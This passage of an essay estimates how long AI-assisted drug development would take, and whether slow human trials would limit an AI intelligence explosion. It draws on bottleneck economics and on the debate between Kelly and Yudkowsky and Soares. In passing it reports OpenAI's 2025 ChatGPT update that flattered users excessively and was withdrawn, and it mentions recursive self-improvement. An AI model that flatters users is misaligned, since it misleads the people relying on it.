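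| Main trial | 10 A | 7 I | 17 I | 0 A | 81 I | 30 A |
| Review | 12 M | 1 I | 12 M | 1 I | 12 M | 1 I |
| **Total with strong AI** | **46** | **14** | **61** | **27** | **125** | **57** |
| Total with today's tools | 143 I | 143 I | 132 I | 132 I | 229 A | 229 A |
| Speed-up | 3.1 | 10 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

The totals for today's tools are based on past programmes where possible and include no savings from AI. Faster reading of medical records, the best-supported saving, would shorten an average programme by about eight months even if it worked everywhere.

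The 12 months before human testing are the low end of the consultancy's estimate. Reformed rules cut this to six months for the cancer drug and the ageing treatment, because the FDA expects its advice on manufacturing data to save at least six months. The one-month review is the FDA's target for its fastest voucher reviews.

### The vaccine

Vaccines approved in the five years before COVID-19 took a median of 112 months from first human test to approval. Adding the average 31 months for discovery and animal testing gives 143 months.

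With strong AI and current rules, the main trial would take about ten months if enrolling 30,000 people takes three months, the two injections are a month apart, and safety follow-up lasts six months. Companies would still run most phases one after another and wait a year for the FDA's decision.

With reformed rules, the programme would look much like Moderna's, so this estimate uses Moderna's dates for everything before the main trial. The main trial would take longer than Moderna's because most infections spread more slowly than COVID-19 did in 2020. If 2% of unvaccinated people fall ill each year, 15,000 people on placebo will have 25 cases a month. Reaching 90 cases, as in Moderna's first analysis, would take 3.6 months. The average participant also needs 1.5 months to join and 1.4 months to get both injections and build immunity, which brings the total to 6.5 months.

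The whole programme would take 14 months, close to the one year that Amodei allows. But it relies on researchers already knowing how to make such a vaccine, as they did for COVID-19.

### The cancer drug

Cancer drugs take an average of 101 months from first human test to approval, or 132 with the earlier work included.

In the estimate for strong AI, early trials take 20 months. Researchers spend eight months raising the dose step by step, then 12 months enrolling about 100 patients and following each for at least six months.

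The main trial measures survival. Suppose half of patients on standard treatment die within a year and the new drug halves the death rate. Researchers need about 65 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. If 18 patients join each month, about the average for a Phase 3 cancer trial, the trial reaches 65 deaths after 14 months. Setting up the trial at the hospitals takes another three months.

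Under reformed rules, regulators would approve the drug if it shrank tumours in the early trials, and the survival trial would come afterwards. The FDA already does this for some cancer drugs. With strong AI and present rules, a drug that qualified would take 44 months (3.7 years) instead of 61. Patients would get it sooner, but for the first year or two nobody would know whether it helped them live longer.

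Survival would be much harder to use as a trial endpoint for a cancer that progresses more slowly. In the STAMPEDE trial of prostate cancer, the survival result for docetaxel took nearly ten years.

### The ageing treatment

Teslo writes that proving an effect on death or lasting health would mean following large numbers of people for decades. Whether it would take that long depends on what the treatment does.

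An adult's yearly risk of death roughly doubles every eight years. Suppose a drug slows ageing by a fifth from age 70, so that the risk doubles every ten years instead. After t years, the death rate with the drug, divided by the rate without it, is

2^(t/10) / 2^(t/8) = 2^(−t/40)

The drug has reduced the death rate by only 1.7% after one year and by 16% after ten. If about 2% of 70-year-olds die each year, a trial of roughly 13,000 people would need ten years to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. Finishing in five years would take about 130,000 people, because the drug would have made little difference by the time most of the deaths occurred.

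A drug that immediately cut the death rate by a fifth would be much easier to test. Researchers would need about 630 deaths, which would occur among the same 13,000 people in under three years. Some treatments for ageing might work this way. A trial that enrolled 80-year-olds would also reach the required number of deaths sooner, but a treatment might do less for people who are already very old.

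The estimate for today's tools uses the drug that slows ageing by a fifth. Its main trial takes 138 months, made up of 5.5 months to open the hospitals, 12 for the average participant to join and 120 of follow-up. The estimate for strong AI assumes a drug that slows ageing by half, which a trial with the same number of people could test in about six years. With a year-long enrolment and a faster start, the main trial takes 81 months.

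Preventing one chronic disease, such as osteoporosis, would usually be quicker. A programme with a three-year trial would take 7.4 years with strong AI under present rules, compared with about 13 years for one with a four-year trial and today's tools.

The estimate for reformed rules assumes a surrogate for ageing that researchers can measure after two years, as they now can with bone density in osteoporosis. No such surrogate exists yet, and researchers can't validate one without completed trials, so the first successful treatment would probably take the full 125 months, while later ones could take 57. Amodei similarly acknowledges in a footnote that AI might double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years without anyone knowing it yet.

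### The inputs that matter most

| Treatment and rules | Change | Total, months |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, reformed rules | 0.2% of people fall ill each year instead of 2% | 14 → 46 |
| Cancer drug, present rules | Early trials take 44 months, as they do for the average drug, instead of 20 | 61 → 85 |
| Cancer drug, present rules | The drug cuts the death rate by 30% instead of half | 61 → 77 |
| Ageing, present rules | The drug slows ageing by a fifth instead of half | 125 → 173 |
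| Ageing, present rules | The first candidate fails in the main trial | 125 → 238 |
| All three, present rules | The work before human testing takes no time | 12 fewer |

Making AI think even faster would barely change the totals, since it could save at most the 12 months before human testing. The totals depend much more on how well the drug works and how soon researchers can measure its effect. For the cancer drug, the biggest uncertainty is the length of early trials, and the 20 months used in the estimate is an assumption.

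Failures could add more time. If each failed candidate reaches the end of the main trial before the team starts again, ten years with strong AI and present rules is enough for three tries at the vaccine and two at the cancer drug, but not even one at ageing. Reformed rules would allow nine tries at the vaccine and four at the cancer drug, but only two at ageing. Amodei's "few tries" are therefore plausible for vaccines under present rules, but for cancer they probably require the reforms he wants.

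### How many programmes could run at once

AI could also bring patients more treatments by letting companies run more programmes at once, though the industry doesn't expect a huge increase soon. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports survey data suggesting that the number of new programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years.

A much larger increase would need many more participants. In the baseline programme, an average trial has 51 people in Phase 1, 235 in Phase 2 and 630 in Phase 3. If each candidate has one trial per phase, and 60% pass Phase 1 and 36% of those pass Phase 2, the average candidate needs 51 + 0.6 × 235 + 0.6 × 0.36 × 630 = 328 participants. About eight candidates enter human testing for each approval, so each approved drug requires about 2,600 participants. The real number is higher because companies often run several trials in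 a phase.

At that rate, 50 approvals a year require about 130,000 participants, and 500 would require 1.3 million. Reducing failures would lower these numbers less than one might expect, because most failures happen before the largest trials. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate would cut the number of participants per approval from 2,600 to about 1,850. If every candidate succeeded, it would fall to 916.

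Stronger drugs would further reduce the number of trial participants needed per approval. If every candidate succeeded and Phase 2 and 3 trials needed only a quarter as many people, each approval would take about 270 participants. Ten times as many drugs could then reach patients with hardly any more participants in total than today. But before approving a drug meant for long-term use, regulators usually want about 1,500 people to have taken it, so this would work mainly for short treatments and deadly diseases.

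The limit on participants also varies by disease. Few adults with cancer join a trial, so many more could, though not everyone qualifies or wants to take part. Hundreds of millions of people are old enough for a trial of an ageing treatment. A disease with 1,000 patients could not support five separate trials of 300 people each.

Trials also need hospitals, nurses and coordinators. If the number of places in trials could grow by an assumed 15% a year, capacity would double in five years and quadruple in ten, well short of a tenfold increase. Some early trials could move to China, where they are faster and cheaper, according to Swissinfo.

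Money is another limit. OpenAI puts the cost of developing one approved drug at about $2.6 billion. At that price, 500 drugs a year would cost $1.3 trillion. Industry leaders in a survey reported by PharmaVoice expect AI to cut development costs by 16%, which would still leave a bill of almost $1.1 trillion a year. Better success rates and smaller trials would have to provide most of the savings.

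Shorter programmes would themselves attract some of the money. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner increases investment in it by 7% to 23%. Strong AI under present rules would shorten the cancer programme by 5.9 years. If the effect compounds with each year saved, investment would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 3.4 (1.07^5.9 to 1.23^5.9). This extrapolates well beyond the one-year change in the study's estimate.

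The same study found that the FDA accepts short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. Companies with ten times as many ideas might therefore spend most of their money on diseases with quick endpoints, and research on ageing would fall further behind.

Regulators would also have more to review. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) warns that the FDA must handle a growing number of drug candidates without becoming a bottleneck, and must resist pressure to accept weaker evidence just because discovery is faster. AI could help FDA reviewers check applications faster.

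## Whether slow human experiments would hold back an intelligence explosion

Clinical trials could still take years even after AI does nearly all the thinking in research. If AI needed the results to improve itself, the trials would also limit an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. But most experiments in AI research run on computers and depend little on human biology.

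### Three feedback loops without a clinical trial

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) divide the process into three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, written for Forethought, an organisation that researches the effects of advanced AI.

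In the software loop, AI improves the methods and data used to train AI, and the resulting better AI improves them further. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, so the same factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots build more chip factories, doing everything from mining the raw materials to running the finished plants.

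| Loop | Whose work AI takes over | Main delays | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI researchers | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Chip researchers and designers | Months to fit new technology into factories, and many more to make a large stock of chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Everyone who builds and runs chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% |

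None of these delays involves testing on people. The longest is comparable in length to a Phase 3 trial, but Davidson and colleagues expect AI to shorten it by inventing faster ways to build. If a trial requires observing patients for two years, no new method can shorten that period.

A loop accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles what the research produces. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite a central estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the figure is below one, the explosion dies out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of AI researchers who double the performance of the next generation, which then improves performance by a factor of only 1.5. The percentages in the table are rough guesses, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation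 and war.

### Indirect routes

Human experiments could still affect AI progress through the people who do the research. A drug or brain implant that made healthy people much better at research would need long trials, because regulators accept little risk for people who aren't ill. Existing drugs don't look promising. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy people stimulants that students often take as "smart drugs", then asked them to solve hard puzzles. The drugs made people put in more effort but work less effectively.

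If a better drug for improving researchers' performance entered human testing in 2027, it would reach the market around 2035 at the median pace. By then, AI may do so much of the research that improving the remaining human researchers' performance would make little difference. Slow trials could therefore deprive AI research of some extra help, but they wouldn't stop it.

Brain research might matter more. In the 1950s and 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of cells in the visual cortex of cats, and their findings inspired a type of neural network that later became very good at recognising images. Researchers may have more to learn from the brain. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, language models by some measures need roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does by adulthood. But recording or scanning a human brain usually takes only hours,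 and researchers don't have to wait years to see whether the volunteer benefits. Engineers can also test ideas for more efficient learning on computers, whether or not the brain uses them.

AI companies already run experiments on people all the time. They ask raters which of two answers is better, and they show different versions of a product to different users. With hundreds of millions of users, they can get a result in days. But these tests can miss a lot. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people excessively, even though a short test had suggested that users liked it. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

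Some effects of AI, such as those of AI companions on children, take years to appear. If governments required long studies before each release, companies would earn less and could buy fewer chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar link in its models, where economic output pays for more computing power and data. But a company could still use an unreleased model for its own research, so a rule about releases would slow the software loop much less than a rule about development.

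### How much AI research AI already does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) described how far coding agents had sped up the company's own AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

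Success rates ranged by type of task from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. This unevenness matters because the tasks people still do take up a growing share of the time. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would be 1.85 times as fast. If they did 79%, it would be 4.8 times as fast.

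AI probably doesn't yet raise research productivity enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They estimate that since coding agents appeared, each extra point on the index has made AI research about 9% more productive. In their model, progress keeps accelerating without more people or computing power only if each point raises productivity by at least 15%. The 9% estimate is rough, but the gain per point has been rising, so it could reach 15% soon.

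Cunningham and colleagues consider three bottlenecks: human researchers, data and computing power. People can therefore hold back AI research as staff, but not as trial participants. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks eventually limit the pace of research, however productive AI becomes at the others. Companies can respond by automating more tasks, but they can't automate the follow-up time in a clinical trial, because there is no work for a machine to take over while researchers wait to measure the patients again.

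### How one slow input limits the total

Economists have a standard formula for production that needs several inputs at once. With two inputs, it is

P = (w·T^θ + (1 − w)·E^θ)^(1/θ)

P is the pace of progress, T is the amount of thinking and E is the amount of experimenting, and all three equal 1 today. The weight w is the importance of thinking. When θ (theta) is negative, the inputs are complements, so extra thinking is worth less and less unless experimenting also increases. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones applies a many-task version of this formula to scientific research.

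Suppose thinking and experimenting have equal weight and θ is −1. The formula becomes

P = 1 / (0.5/T + 0.5/E)

If AI increases thinking a hundredfold and experimenting stays the same, P is 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or 1.98. Infinite thinking would raise it only to 2. With θ at −1, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, so it gives the same limits as when part of the research time can't be shortened.

For other values of θ, the maximum is (1 − w)^(1/θ).

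| θ | Maximum speed-up if the slow input has half the weight | If it has a tenth of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 10 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 100 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 100,000 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 10 billion |
| 0 | No limit | No limit |

The answer depends heavily on θ, which is hard to measure. Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields in 2019 and got a value of about −1 for the typical field. However, they studied differences in what people contributed to a team, and machines may not follow the same pattern. Jones also argues from experience with computers, which invert matrices many orders of magnitude faster than people do but have not sped up economics by nearly as much.

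Jones assumes that researchers can move money from tasks that become cheap to tasks that remain slow. Suppose a third of research spending goes to machines, θ is −1, and the machines become infinitely productive. Progress would be 1.5 times as fast if spending on other tasks stayed the same, and 2.25 times as fast if researchers spent the savings on the slow tasks. In medicine, the savings could pay for more trials or more participants. This would raise throughput but wouldn't shorten the follow-up of each participant.

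AI speeds up research more by taking over more tasks than by getting better at a few. In Jones's example, infinitely capable AI that takes over a quarter of the tasks people now do makes progress at most 4 times as fast. If it takes over 90%, the limit is 225 times. He thinks superintelligent AI could speed up mathematics and software enormously, but might speed up drug development only modestly, because so much of drug development consists of experiments.

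The slow input in AI research is computing power for experiments. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson argues that θ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, so the limit on the speed-up would be high. More efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, and researchers can use small models to learn how a large one is likely to behave. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone could multiply effective computing power at least 100,000-fold within a year, despite the shortage of chips.

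Medicine lacks a good equivalent of the small model. A surrogate endpoint comes closest, but researchers can validate one only with completed trials.

The formula becomes unreliable when inputs change a lot. One reader of Davidson's post imagines a world where the only AI researcher is Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical AI company employee. With θ at −0.4, the formula implies that even billions of superintelligent assistants could progress only a few times faster than Bob, but real AI companies already far exceed that. This is a good reason to distrust precise limits on AI research. The limit on trials is more certain because it comes from follow-up time, not the formula.

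### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in ten years. They estimate that this requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, after allowing for duplicated work and for ideas becoming harder to find. Even in their conservative scenario, once AI does as much research as people do, its effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

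They accept that experiments and equipment would slow things down, and they cite human drug trials as hard to speed up. To allow for this, they round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten, which still leaves a thousandfold margin. But multiplying the requirement by ten allows for the delay only if extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. If thinking and experiments are strong complements, no amount of extra thinking can do that, so the margin is less reassuring than it looks.

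Their other argument is much better. Overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field doesn't set it. Even if medicine made no progress, mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few slow experiments could together produce a century's worth of advances.

Jones is less optimistic about the whole economy because of what he calls a "double bottleneck". Slow tasks hold back each field, and slow fields then hold back the economy, since people want food, housing and health care as well as software. William Baumol described a similar effect in 1967. As some goods become cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on the ones that don't.

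Health care accounts for about 18% of the American economy. Suppose everything else becomes ten times as productive, health care doesn't improve at all, and θ is −1. If workers and money can move freely, total output rises about fivefold, and health care's share of spending grows from 18% to 41%. Even infinite productivity elsewhere would raise total output only about 31-fold. A standstill in health care would therefore seriously limit growth, but total output could still increase enormously.

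Slow trials would also hold back much less than all of health care. They delay new treatments, but hospitals can keep using existing ones, and AI could improve diagnosis, nursing and paperwork in the meantime.

Human experiments are one of many slow inputs to the economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a working paper (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), models an economy in which the scarcest tasks limit output. If AI continues past patterns of automation, yearly growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes explode, but not until around 2060. In both cases the main obstacle is work that people still do, and clinical trials are a small part of that work.

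Other economists are more optimistic. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and others in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Economists on the two sides mostly disagree about how quickly AI can take over the remaining tasks. That speed matters much more for the economy than how long a trial takes.

Trials matter more if progress means longer and healthier lives. Benjamin Jones points out that people depend on many organs and can die if any one fails. If cancer were cured, people would still die of heart disease and dementia, so large gains in lifespan would require many successful treatments, most of which would need their own trials.

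### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a well-known case against sudden progress in *Thinkism*, on his blog The Technium. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, dates it to late 2008. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. He adds that experiments on living things take "calendar time", and that even a fast simulation of a cell has to be checked against real cells, which live at their own pace.

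Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, answer this kind of objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. They concede that fast minds would sometimes have to wait for experiments, but think intelligent researchers would notice the delay and find ways around it. The table applies their suggestions to medicine.

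| Way around the wait | Where it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer in existing data | Old osteoporosis trials showed that bone density predicts fractures | Nobody has data on a target that no drug has acted on |
| Find a faster test | Blood pressure predicts strokes | Pelacarsen greatly lowered lipoprotein(a) but didn't prevent heart attacks |
| Run many quick tests at once | Small early trials of a hundred different drugs | The tests may all be too short to show a delayed harm |
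| Answer several questions in one test | RECOVERY tested several COVID-19 drugs | Each answer still has to wait for its endpoint |
| Build faster equipment | Laboratory work | No equipment makes a person age faster |
| Prepare for every likely answer and skip the test | Moderna made vaccine doses before it knew whether they worked | Someone has to take the untested treatment |

Skipping the test works much better in engineering than in medicine. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of early GPS satellites, which carried software for two clocks, one that followed Einstein's theory of relativity and one that didn't. Engineers could switch to whichever turned out to be right. Doctors can't safely give a patient ten possible cures at once, because the drugs may interact. If they skip the trial and give everyone the most promising drug, they are still testing it on its first users, usually without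 a control group for comparison.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that clever people can learn more from existing data than others expect. Einstein's theory of gravity already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so careful thinkers had good reason to believe it before astronomers tested it during the 1919 eclipse. But a few equations describe a planet's orbit very well, while a drug can affect thousands of processes in the body that nobody has measured. Cardiologists and an AI forecaster both had plenty of data about pelacarsen and expected it to work.

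*Think Twice* adds that people often overlook discoveries for centuries. Ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783. Medicine has probably overlooked things too. Dexamethasone had been on sale for about 60 years when RECOVERY showed that it saved lives among people with severe COVID-19. An AI might find many such uses for old drugs, whose common side effects doctors already know. Trials would still be needed to test these ideas, since many doctors also believed in hydroxychloroquine, another old drug, before trials showed that it didn't help patients hospitalized with COVID-19.

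For human trials, Kelly is right about follow-up time, especially for the first drug with a new mechanism. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about much of the rest, because follow-up after the last enrolment takes about 31% of an average Phase 3 trial, and better thinking could reduce the paperwork and the number of participants and failed attempts. Their suggestions also work better over time, because every completed trial provides data that can shorten later ones.

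Kelly's argument is much weaker against an intelligence explosion itself. His main examples are cancer, ageing, nuclear fusion and particle physics, where researchers need living cells or huge machines. An AI system can test a new training method using only computers, though a large experiment may use thousands of chips for weeks.

### What happens when fields move at different speeds

Fields that don't need human trials would probably pull ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing down everything that doesn't speed up. A century of technological progress in a decade would be like living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If other fields moved ten times as fast, they would go through 83 years' worth of change during the 8.3 years a drug spent in human testing.

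Some treatments would be out of date before their trials ended. A company might hesitate to spend $500 million on a trial if it expected AI to design a better drug next year. But the better drug would need a trial too, and a company that always waited for the next design would never get a drug to patients. Adaptive platform trials would help, because researchers could add the new drug to a trial already under way.

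Medical benefits would also arrive later than many other changes. The estimate for a treatment that slows ageing was 125 months under present rules, even with strong AI. People could lose jobs to AI, and governments could acquire new weapons, years before anyone got the cures AI companies talk about. This might turn voters against AI even if its eventual benefits were very large.

The most dangerous gap is between biological threats and defences against them. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because a useful product needs every part to work, while an attacker can do great harm by damaging one. He gives the example of someone using AI to hack a virology laboratory. Unlike attackers, vaccine developers need a regulator's approval and have to show that their product is safe and works reliably, because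 they plan to give it to millions of healthy people.

Since 2002 the FDA has been able to approve treatments for certain deadly threats based on animal evidence that they work, when testing their effectiveness in people would be unethical or impractical. Developers still have to test safety in people. In 2018 the FDA approved the smallpox drug tecovirimat this way, after safety tests in 359 healthy volunteers. In 2024, a trial of almost 600 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo found that the drug didn't heal the sores of mpox, a related disease, any faster than a placebo. Tecovirimat might still work against smallpox, but the result shows how uncertain animal evidence can be.

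Some defences against biological threats need little or no testing on patients. Governments can stockpile good masks, clean the air in buildings, look for new viruses in sewage and make companies that sell DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. AI could help improve all of these quickly. If vaccines will lag behind threats, there is a fairly strong case for spending on these defences now.

### Whether looser rules would close the gap

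Others would say that this lag is mostly a choice. Regulators moved much faster for COVID-19 vaccines, and a government facing a deadly engineered virus could move faster still. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the FDA's advisers did not meet to discuss Pfizer's vaccine until almost a month after the company announced its Phase 3 results. They suggest that one reason may be a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Pfizer was still collecting the required safety data for the first week or so of that month, but the FDA could probably have avoided most of the remaining delay.

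Governments could also save much more than a few weeks by accepting more risk. They could allow challenge studies early, or offer a vaccine to volunteers as soon as the first trials showed that it produced an immune response. If a virus killed a large share of the people it infected, waiting for Phase 3 could easily cause more deaths than a bad vaccine would.

Russia tried something like this in August 2020, when it approved its Sputnik V vaccine before Phase 3 had begun. The vaccine later turned out to work well, but Russia didn't start mass vaccination until December, the same month as Britain and the United States, partly because it had trouble making enough doses. In a survey in early 2021, 62% of Russians said they didn't want the vaccine. Early approval saved little time, though a country with factories ready and a more trusting public might have gained several months.

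Emergency rules would help less with slow diseases. If a government let people take an Alzheimer's or ageing drug after a small early trial, patients would get it years sooner. But finding out whether it worked could take longer than it does now, because people who can already get a drug have less reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo.
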